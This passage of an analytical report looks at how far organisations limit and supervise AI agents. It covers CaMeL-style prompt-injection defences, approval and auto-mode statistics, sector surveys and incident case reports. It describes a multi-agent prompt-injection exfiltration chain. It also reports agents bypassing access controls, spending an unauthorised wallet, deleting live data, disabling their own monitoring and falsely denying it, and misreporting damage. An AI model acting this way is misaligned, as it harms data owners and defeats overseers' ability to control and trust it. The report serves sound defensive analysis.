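| What happened | Limit that would probably have helped |
|---|---|
| An agent sent someone who wasn't its owner a list of 124 emails, then the text of nine unrelated ones | Access only to the requester's own messages |
| A researcher took the owner's display name, opened a new private chat and got the agent to delete its memory files | An identity check outside the model, and backups |
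| Two agents told to reply to each other kept going for at least nine days | A cap on messages or running time |
| About ten emails with 10 MB attachments overwhelmed a mail server | A storage cap |
| An agent followed rules in an online document that an outsider could edit, and removed people from the chat server | No permission to remove people |

Some of these failures cost little. The nine-day conversation used only about 60,000 tokens, but it had no set end, and a busier exchange without one could have cost a lot.

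Another case shows that a missing permission can make things worse. A researcher asked an agent to delete an email that contained a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, but it had command access. After the researcher approved the idea twice, the agent reset its whole email setup and lost access to its mail. It reported that the secret was gone, although the email was still on the provider's server. As in Ji and colleagues' tests of Claude Code, taking away a narrow tool gives little protection if the agent still has a broad one that can do the same thing.

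The agents also resisted many attacks. One refused more than 14 variations of disguised instructions. Another refused to alter email records directly, even though it had access to the files. But nothing outside the model enforced that refusal, and such refusals were inconsistent. One agent refused to disclose a Social Security number when a researcher asked for it directly, but did so when asked for the whole email.

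Shapira and colleagues looked for vulnerabilities and didn't try to estimate how often agents fail. A single success after many attempts was enough for a case study. They had no comparison group of agents with tighter limits, so the study can't show how many failures any given limit would prevent. They argue that better engineering could fix some problems, but that prompt injection is structural because a language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text.

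### Experiments with enforced limits

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates instructions from data outside the model. It works in three steps:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program that sets out which actions to take.
2. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material. It can summarise them or extract facts, but it can't use tools.
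3. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can block actions that break a policy, such as sending private data to an outsider.

Text planted in an invoice can't add a step to the program, so an instruction to pay a second account has no effect. But a false account number in the normal place can still reach the payment step as data. To stop that, the firm needs a policy that allows payments only to accounts on an approved list.

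*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) found that agents protected in this way can be insecure as a group. In the paper's example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The coordinator gets the data from a database agent and passes a summary to a notification agent. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to send a copy to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator handle this instruction only as data, but the coordinator includes it in its message to the notification agent. The notification agent treats the whole message as its user's instructions and emails the applicants' details to the outside address.

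They prove that this weakness can occur in any hierarchy of two or more such agents that reads untrusted data, provided agents can use one tool's results in their instructions to another. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and its software blocks any instruction that contains data from a tool. They tested it with 949 attacks on each of five models.

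| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

None of the 949 attempts succeeded, but the true success rate for attacks like these could still be as high as 0.4%. An attacker who studied the system and adapted might succeed more often. The same caution applies to GPT-5.5's record of no successful attacks without CaMeL, since attacks in a larger outside test succeeded against every leading model.

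The agents completed fewer tasks with this security in place. On 112 multi-step professional tasks from a different benchmark, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for the strongest two. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) had described CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an unprotected agent's, but on an earlier benchmark for single agents. Success rates fell partly because the privileged model has to write its program before it sees any data, so the agent can't change its plan when a result is unexpected.

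A model's own caution can also reduce its usefulness. Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in the security benchmark, even though they contained no planted instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that the model associated the test environment with attacks.

Whether multi-CaMeL is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are and what they cost. Suppose each failed invoice goes to the clerk, which costs the firm $12, and a successful attack costs $2,000. With the five models' average results, protection costs about $3 an invoice and pays for itself if more than 1.2% of invoices contain an attack. With the two strongest models, that threshold is about 11%, because attacks rarely succeed even without protection. If losses were uncapped and an attack could cost $1 million, protecting the two strongest models would be worthwhile even if only one invoice in 4,400 contained an attack.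 A payment cap is therefore a simpler measure that removes much of the need for CaMeL. These thresholds combine results from two benchmarks. Multi-CaMeL would probably cost the firm less than they assume, because paying an invoice follows much the same steps every time.

### What less authority costs

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* contains a simple model of how much authority to give an agent. It uses five levels.

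| Level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Read files, mail and calendars |
| 1 | Draft work that has no outside effect |
| 2 | Send emails, messages and invitations |
| 3 | Run code, change its workspace and call paid services |
| 4 | Spend money, sign, delete and contact third parties, with a person's approval each time |

An agent almost always fails a task that needs more authority than it has. The risk of an incident also rises with the square of its authority, $a$:

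$$r(a) = \rho a^2$$

Here $\rho$ scales the risk. An agent at level 4 has four times the risk of one at level 2 and 16 times that of one at level 1. The four steps from level 0 to level 4 add $1\rho$, $3\rho$, $5\rho$ and $7\rho$, so each step must allow more valuable work than the last to be worth the extra risk.

Of the limits described earlier, least privilege lowers $a$. Keeping an agent off live systems rules out much of the work at level 3, and spending caps restrict level 4. Two-person approval allows level 4 work but takes more staff time. Reversible actions and a reliable way to stop all copies reduce $\rho$, so the agent can keep its authority with less risk. These two measures reduce usefulness the least, which is a good reason to set them up first.

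The paper's simulation suggests that limiting an agent's authority can greatly reduce its return on investment. Cutting an agent's average authority level from 3.6 to 1 lowered the return by 75%. Fixing authority at level 2, instead of letting it rise with the agent's record, lowered the return by 48% and the share of tasks completed from 81% to 66%. Much of this loss comes from how the simulation distributes value. Complex tasks make up 15% of the work but carry about 63% of the value, and an agent stuck at level 2 can't complete many of them.

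These percentages overstate how much value is lost, on net, by limiting agents. The simulation defines return on investment as the value of completed tasks divided by the cost of computing, delay and verification. It doesn't subtract losses from incidents, so it counts the work that extra authority makes possible but not the damage. It also leaves out the time people spend approving level 4 actions. The square in the risk formula is an assumption, and the paper doesn't estimate $\rho$ from real agents.

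An organisation can still use the model's structure by listing its tasks, the authority each needs and what each is worth. If most of the value is in drafting and sorting, strict limits sacrifice little of it. For the invoice firm, almost all the value is in level 4 work, because paying suppliers means spending money. The firm would do better to let the agent keep that authority but narrow it with spending caps and approved accounts.

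### Which tasks to allow at all

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are more cautious. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced their joint guidance on 1 May 2026. The guidance divides the risks of agents into five categories and gives a scenario for each. The procurement agent described earlier illustrates privilege risk.

| Other category | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on permissions it checked only at start-up. An attacker who takes over its scheduling component reaches accounts, billing and refunds. |
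| Behaviour | An insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and tidy up the firewall logs. It deletes the logs, because its permissions allow it to. |
| Structural | Agents keep handing each other unclear subtasks until the system runs short of resources. They then accept each other's invented results, and one picks a malicious tool. |
| Accountability | Several agents share a decision on a payment and get it wrong. Nobody can tell from the scattered logs which one caused the error. |

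The advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Organisations should deploy them gradually and put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. For now, they should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly.

The guidance tells organisations to rate actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but not how low a risk has to be. It gives no thresholds, failure rates or costs, and doesn't rank its long list of controls. It also recommends human approval for high-impact actions, which an agent restricted to low-risk work would rarely attempt. One way to reconcile this approval step with that restriction is to judge a task's risk with the agent's limits in place. Preparing payments for a clerk to release is much less risky than sending them. On that reading, the invoice firm could follow the guidance by starting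 with drafts.

Tomašev and colleagues would give agents temporary access to high-stakes areas such as healthcare and critical infrastructure, with a person's approval where appropriate. Routine, reversible work would need only standing permissions. They would also let an agent's authority grow with trust, so that a new agent has transaction caps and mandatory oversight while a proven one works with little intervention. Someone must be able to verify the outcome of each task precisely. If nobody can, the organisation should divide the task into smaller parts until each is verifiable.

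Under both approaches, a new agent would start on easy, reversible work. They differ on what a good record should allow it to do next. The agencies support graduated autonomy but advise keeping agents to low-risk tasks. Tomašev and colleagues say more about high-stakes work, but their framework is a proposal with no experiments to support it. They also point out that an agent can build a good reputation by taking only simple tasks. A cautious organisation can accidentally create the same misleading record by giving a new agent its easiest cases.

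### Loosening limits in stages

A pilot in Utah applies staged release to medicine. Since 5 October 2026, an AI system from the company Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). A physician must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and from then on a physician checks a sample every week. The system can prescribe only topical treatments from a short list.

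By the rule of three, 100 cases without an error would rule out an error rate above about 3%, and 500 would rule out one above about 0.6%. These limits assume the physicians notice every error. If they missed 30%, the limits would be about 4.3% and 0.9%. Even with perfect review, a system that passed 500 cases could make up to 60 errors in its next 10,000.

Those 500 cases would provide little evidence about patients with rare conditions. If one patient in 2,000 has a condition that makes a treatment unsafe, there is a 78% chance that none of the 500 has it. A physician's agreement also doesn't guarantee a good result, because side effects may appear weeks later. For the first 100 patients, the pilot has to record what the system chose before the physician corrected it, or the corrections will make the system look better than it is.

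Whether an error rate of 0.6% is acceptable depends on how much harm an error can do. A poor choice of acne cream usually does limited harm, and the patient can stop using it. The short list therefore provides much of the protection, starting with the first patient. Utah also lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions, where some mistakes could be far more serious. The same 500 clean cases would be a weaker reason to relax oversight there.

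The weekly sample, by contrast, is meant to detect whether the system gets worse. Suppose a physician checks 20 cases a week and catches 70% of the errors in them. If the error rate rose to 5%, the physician would have about a 51% chance of finding at least one error in the first week and an 88% chance within three weeks. If the company replaced the underlying model, the earlier cases would be much weaker evidence about the new version, so it would make sense to return to reviewing every prescription for a while.

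The invoice firm would pass its 500th case on the first day, so it should base its stages on the type of payment as well as the number of cases. It could start by having the agent draft payments for a clerk to release, then let the agent make small payments to known suppliers, and allow larger payments only after enough clean cases of that kind. It also needs a rule for tightening limits. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, an agent loses authority automatically after a verified incident, which avoids an argument about whether one failure was bad luck. But the same system lets an agent run code once its reputation score reaches 0.8 out of 1 and it has enough budget in reserve. That score is too coarse to establish that serious failures are rare.

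## How organisations supervise agents in practice

Vendors' usage records give some idea of how closely people supervise agents in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which lets other companies' software use Claude models. A tool call is a single action, such as editing a file or sending an email. A Claude model estimated from the context how risky each call was and whether anyone was supervising it.

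- 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule that a person must approve some actions.
- 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer.

The 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample. These percentages don't show whether people supervised the irreversible actions.

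The 73% figure could be too high or too low. Anthropic checked the model's classifications and found that they were nearly always right when the model detected no human involvement. But the model sometimes detected involvement where there was none, perhaps because the agent was processing a message that a person had written. Anthropic therefore treats the figure as an upper bound. But the company sees only what passes through its API, so an agent can look unsupervised in these records even if a customer's staff review its finished work before using it. Anthropic also can't tell real work from tests, and it believes that many of the riskiest actions, such as planting code to steal access keys, were security evaluations.

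The sample counts each action separately, so an agent that edits files 500 times has 500 times the weight of one that makes a single large payment. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent, so the averages are weak evidence about finance or medicine.

### Why complex work gets less supervision

People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as changing a line of code, but only 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One reason Anthropic suggests is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. At ten seconds per approval, a five-step task takes less than a minute of someone's time, but a 500-step task takes 83 minutes. Another is that experienced users give agents more independence and may bring them harder tasks. Some of the gap could be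 measurement error, if the model mistakenly identified human involvement more often on simple tasks.

Anthropic can't see how experienced its API customers are, so the evidence for the second reason comes from Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time. Among those with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

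These two habits are related. Users who approve each command rarely need to interrupt the agent because they can stop it by refusing the next command, while users who have turned approvals off have to watch it and step in when it goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise their agents, but in a different way.

That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. New users may approve more because Claude Code required approvals by default at the time and they hadn't changed the setting. People who distrusted the agent were also less likely to stay for 750 sessions.

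Most interruptions probably weren't safety checks. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The agent's median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to notice a harmful command before it finishes. Frequent interruptions are therefore evidence that people are paying some attention, but not that they would catch a serious mistake in time.

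Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. An agent that asks when it is unsure what the user wants may still take a harmful action without asking if it is confident.

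Anthropic argues that current models could handle more independence than people give them. Among its own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is good evidence that the agent became more useful, but much weaker evidence about rare, serious failures, which hardly affect an average success rate.

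### What developers report

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners who build agents and interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed systems. Of the practitioners surveyed, 86 described a system in production or in a pilot.

*Measuring Agents in Production* reports that, of the 60 deployed agents for which it has data, 68% run for at most ten steps before a person steps in, and 47% run for fewer than five. Human evaluation was the most common way to check whether an agent's output was right. Of the 31 teams that answered this question, 23 (74%) used it, while 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. The paper describes teams as depending primarily on human evaluation, but teams could choose several methods, so these figures don't show which one was their main method.

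In 16 of the 20 systems described in the interviews, people had laid out the workflow in advance. In one insurance system, the agent always looks up a patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Six teams gave their agents read-only access, so an agent could diagnose a fault and propose a fix, but an engineer had to carry it out. Another team gave its agent the same permissions as the person using it, but found that the agent could get around those permissions when tools or documents had conflicting settings.

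Some teams had a language model score its confidence in each output. They sent the low-scoring outputs to experts, along with a random sample of the rest.

In Anthropic's records, the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This does not necessarily contradict the ten-step figure, because the two studies count different things. For example, if nine agents each stop for a person after ten steps and a tenth agent runs for 910, then 90% of the agents stop early but account for only 9% of the steps.

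Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through their professional networks, a Berkeley course and industry events. Some companies couldn't take part because of their own policies. The study covered agents that had reached users, so its results don't show how teams supervised the agents they abandoned.

The data in both studies are also getting old. Pan and colleagues collected theirs for *Measuring Agents in Production* between April and November 2025, and the teams they interviewed were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. The version presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 has the same headline figures. Anthropic's data come from late 2025 and early 2026.

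### Approvals in mid-2026

In newer figures that Anthropic published in August 2026, Claude Code users approved 97% of the agent's requests to take individual actions but rejected 39% of its plans for whole tasks.

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were harmful. The experiment in which paid testers blocked only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands is much better evidence of poor checking.

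Users probably rejected most of those plans because they wanted something different, not because the plans were dangerous. Even so, the 39% figure is some evidence that people read plans. An agent presents its plan once, before starting work, and describes the whole task in ordinary language. The invoice firm could ask a clerk to approve one payment plan a day, with new accounts and unusual amounts at the top, instead of 500 separate payments. Something outside the agent would then have to check that the payments matched the plan.

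Many Claude Code users had already stopped approving commands one at a time. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and at least 48% of those users had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. 62% of users had bypassed the checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. These figures don't show how many sessions ran on an isolated machine, where skipping approvals is much safer, or how often someone reviewed the code afterwards.

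One reason people skip approvals is the volume of work. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Since 14 August, new sessions on its individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. As a result, an automated checker now makes most of the decisions covered by the 97% figure.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, now also uses an automated checker by default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that most actions never reach the checker, because a list of permitted commands or a sandbox already covers them. The checker can open files before it decides, so it can examine what a script does before the agent runs it. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats include at least one interruption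 for the user. These rates show that the checker rarely gets in the way, but they don't measure how many harmful actions it misses.

Some users bring back human approval for particular kinds of work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how staff at three Anthropic customers use Claude Code. An engineer at the software company Gusto leaves auto mode and checks each command by hand when working on live infrastructure. At Garner Health, a manager has configured the checker not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning. Nobody approved the agent's steps overnight, but an engineer could still review the changes before using them. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so the examples don't show how common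 these practices are.

### Comparing manual and automatic sessions

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of manual sessions and 2.4% of automatic ones. This difference does not mean that switching to auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half.

People like the Gusto engineer choose manual approval for their most dangerous work. Manual sessions could therefore contain more serious harm even if manual approval protected people better, just as patients in intensive care die more often than patients on an ordinary ward. Anthropic's definition of serious harm makes this more likely. Harm had to score at least 7 out of 10, with deleting rows from a live database given as an example of a 7, and an agent could hardly do that much damage without access to something important.

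The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which cause serious harm. If the safety systems flag all the harmful sessions and enough harmless ones to bring the totals to 1,000 manual and 2,625 automatic sessions, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally safe. Something like this could happen if automatic sessions are longer and contain more to flag. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions in each mode or the share it flagged, so the bias could also run the other way.

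The comparison also covers only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. To measure the effect of auto mode, Anthropic would have to assign similar users to the two modes at random and count serious harm across all their sessions.

### Banks, hospitals and infrastructure

Sector surveys cover agents from many vendors, but they depend on what organisations know and are willing to report. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, asked firms how much autonomy their agents have. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 answered the detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the results.

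| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% |
| Act with some autonomy, but need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

The last row represents only about two firms. No more than 9% of firms used agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, or planned to within a year. If the invoice firm lets its agent send payments, it will be doing what few of these financial firms plan to do. An agent that drafts payments for a clerk to release would be much closer to their usual practice.

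The firms had stronger controls on AI before deployment than afterwards. According to DIGIT, 94% had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews. They also understood the systems they built much better than the ones they bought. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 77% relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built, compared with 24% for third-party systems.

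Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 81% of firms relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract for the most important third-party systems. That is a weak basis for trust if the vendor publishes little about its testing, which Staufer and colleagues found was usually the case.

The survey describes only the firms that took part, not the whole sector. It also counts every firm equally, although the ten respondents with the most AI systems had 62% of the highly important systems. The 2% of firms with broadly autonomous agents could therefore have much more or less than 2% of the agents in use.

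Firms may also have agents that their managers don't know about. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) describes a survey by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries. Of these leaders, 92% said at least one language model at their bank had been developed or was running outside formal governance. SAS sells AI governance software, so it has an interest in finding such gaps.

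Estimates of how many organisations use agents vary widely. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* (2026, in Chinese) reports that Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups and their 78 licensed affiliates in July and August 2026. TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) cites a survey of financial firms by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. Becker's Hospital Review's *43% of healthcare leaders piloting agentic AI* (2026) describes a survey of US healthcare executives by Microsoft and the Health Management Academy.

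| Respondents | Using agents | Piloting agents |
|---|---|---|
| UK financial firms | 80% | – |
| Banks in 31 countries | 41% | – |
| Hong Kong financial firms | 30% | 25% |
| Financial firms in the Cambridge survey | 23% | 29% |
| US healthcare providers | 3% | 43% |

Some of these differences are probably real. Hospitals have good reasons to be slower than banks, and a third of the healthcare executives had no plans to explore agents in the next year or two. But surveys differ in what they count as an agent, and firms that use a lot of AI may be more willing to answer a long questionnaire about it. The healthcare figures are from early 2026, and they measure adoption rather than how much agents are allowed to do on their own.

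Comparable figures for power, water and transport operators are hard to find. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say only that agents are spreading in these sectors, without giving figures.

Financial regulators mostly don't require a person to approve everything an agent does. Hong Kong's regulator wants controls proportionate to an application's authority and potential impact, and doesn't require human approval of every output or action. In draft guidance, the Financial Stability Board, which sets international standards, proposes human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain size. Anthropic also argues against requiring approval of every action, although as a vendor it benefits from lighter rules.

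People who spoke to Reuters said US bank regulators are asking banks what limits they place on agents, who approves and monitors the agents' actions, whether the banks can audit the agents' decisions, and how they would shut an agent down (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Khaleej Times, 2026). Many banks may struggle to answer the last question, since 42% in the survey of 300 banking leaders had no defined "kill switch" for AI models that cross preset limits.

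## Case reports of agents failing in important roles

Surveys show which controls organisations have, and case reports give some idea of how those controls fail. However, the people who know most about a failure often have reasons to play it down.

### Amazon's outages

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption, according to a Financial Times investigation reported by The Standard. Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes. But the agent had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected, according to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*. One of the newspaper's sources called such outages "small but entirely foreseeable",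 as quoted in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

Amazon replied that the cause was misconfigured access controls, not AI, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the problem. Afterwards, it required peer review for access to live systems. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for agents.

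The two accounts are mostly compatible. The permissions explain why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same access could have done the same damage. But Amazon would need evidence that engineers make this mistake about as often as agents do to show that using an agent made no difference.

The newspaper's sources also described a second outage, but Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false. Gizmodo reports that the other incident didn't affect any customer-facing AWS service, so part of the dispute may be about what counts as affecting AWS. Amazon has a product to defend, Kiro. Gizmodo notes that Amazon pushed employees to use it when many would have preferred rival tools, which could have influenced the sources' accounts.

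More serious outages followed in Amazon's online shop. In one week in March 2026 it had several, including one that blocked checkout, account access and pricing for six hours and affected millions of customers, according to Wharton's *What the Amazon Outage Reveals about Enterprise Risk*. Rogelberg (2026) reported in Fortune on the mandatory meeting Amazon held about the outages. An internal briefing linked a "trend of incidents" to changes engineers had made with the help of generative AI. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes.

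Amazon responded that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and that its root cause was an engineer acting on inaccurate information, not faulty AI-written code. If so, the reported sign-off rule would have helped only if the senior engineer had checked the reasons for the change as well as the code. The rule also gives senior engineers more to approve, which increases the risk of approval fatigue.

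### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. The agent could write to the application's live database. Lemkin had told it to change nothing without permission, but it ran a command that wiped records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, but he recovered it with Replit's ordinary rollback feature.

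The only check on the agent was a written instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced automatic separation of test and live databases, along with a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. The separation is the more important fix because it still works if the agent ignores its instructions. The agent also wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered, and a customer who believed it might have abandoned that data. This is a reason to have a person investigate the damage after a failure.

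### OpenAI's disclosures

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most of them happened in May or June, but the company didn't discover or disclose them until months later. Most arose while OpenAI was developing and testing its systems, not in products that customers were using.

An internal model on a research task got around a government website's access controls after the site blocked its request, then downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Its written reasoning included repeated questions about whether this was ethical. An automated grader marked some of the resulting answers as correct. Training rewards whatever the grader accepts, so this could make such behavior more likely. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has suggested that rewards for undetected cheating also contributed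 to an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face.

In another case, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it and spent the money in it to complete a task. It questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that the funds were effectively abandoned because anyone could find the wallet's details. The model made the payment on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered it in September.

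OpenAI says that it has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, improved its grading, and extended its monitoring to all of this work. The last change implies that some of the work previously ran without such monitoring. Better grading may be hard to achieve with AI graders alone. In the most recent of the 19 cases, on 6 October, a model that OpenAI used as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

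Agents have also interfered with the monitoring itself. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, an ABC News report from October 2026, describes two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause could be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Whatever the cause, an organisation can't rely on monitoring that the monitored agent can change.

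### The Medicare breach

The breach of an Australian government website is the case with the best public timeline. An internal OpenAI agent tasked with researching medical spending had internet access but lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, after failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme.

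OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or deleted data, so the direct damage was small. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct how long the news took to reach the government's leaders.

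| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it, made by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. Its email about the breach then went to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Anthony Albanese was angry about the delay and raised it with OpenAI's chief executive.

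A spending limit can lose much of its benefit if fraud goes unnoticed for long. The invoice firm's cap of 25 payments a day to new accounts held its worst loss to $150,000, assuming someone noticed the fraud within three days. If the firm took as long to notice as OpenAI took to record the Medicare breach, 38 working days, it would lose about $1.9 million. Unpaid suppliers would probably complain long before then. Services Australia had no such warning, because the agent copied information and left the originals in place.

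Albanese has since accepted a review's recommendation that AI companies be required to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government also plans a regulator that can enforce significant penalties, under legislation it intends to introduce in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic, which can currently choose whether to notify anyone of data breaches by their agents, told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report them.

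### AI laboratories as deployers

The Medicare case shows why AI laboratories count among the organisations that deploy less-verified agents. They are the first to use their newest models, when they know least about them. They also sometimes turn off safeguards to measure what a model can do, and an agent with internet access can do damage even during a test.

In four incidents, Claude models reached outsiders' systems during misconfigured security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the models could reach the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and the company found the fourth incident only while gathering material for outside evaluators.

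The company first told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. It later backed away from that explanation. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company also temporarily stopped running many tests with internet access and added real-time monitoring to web-search tests that still need a connection.

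Laboratories also use agents for their own research and engineering, which is a critical role because a mistake there could affect later models or their safeguards. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August risk report records an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of ends their developers didn't intend. It says the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, roughly the skill to do serious harm unnoticed, and are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment throughout their behaviour. If a model did try to cause harm, Anthropic's safeguards might prevent it, but the report calls catastrophic harm from hidden, pervasive misalignment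 only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They relied less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, because they found the evidence for these weak. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

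The reason for agreeing matters as much as the agreement. In a simplified version of the argument, the risk is a product of three probabilities, each of which assumes that the previous conditions hold:

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{misaligned}) \times P(\text{capable of catastrophe}) \times P(\text{safeguards fail})$$

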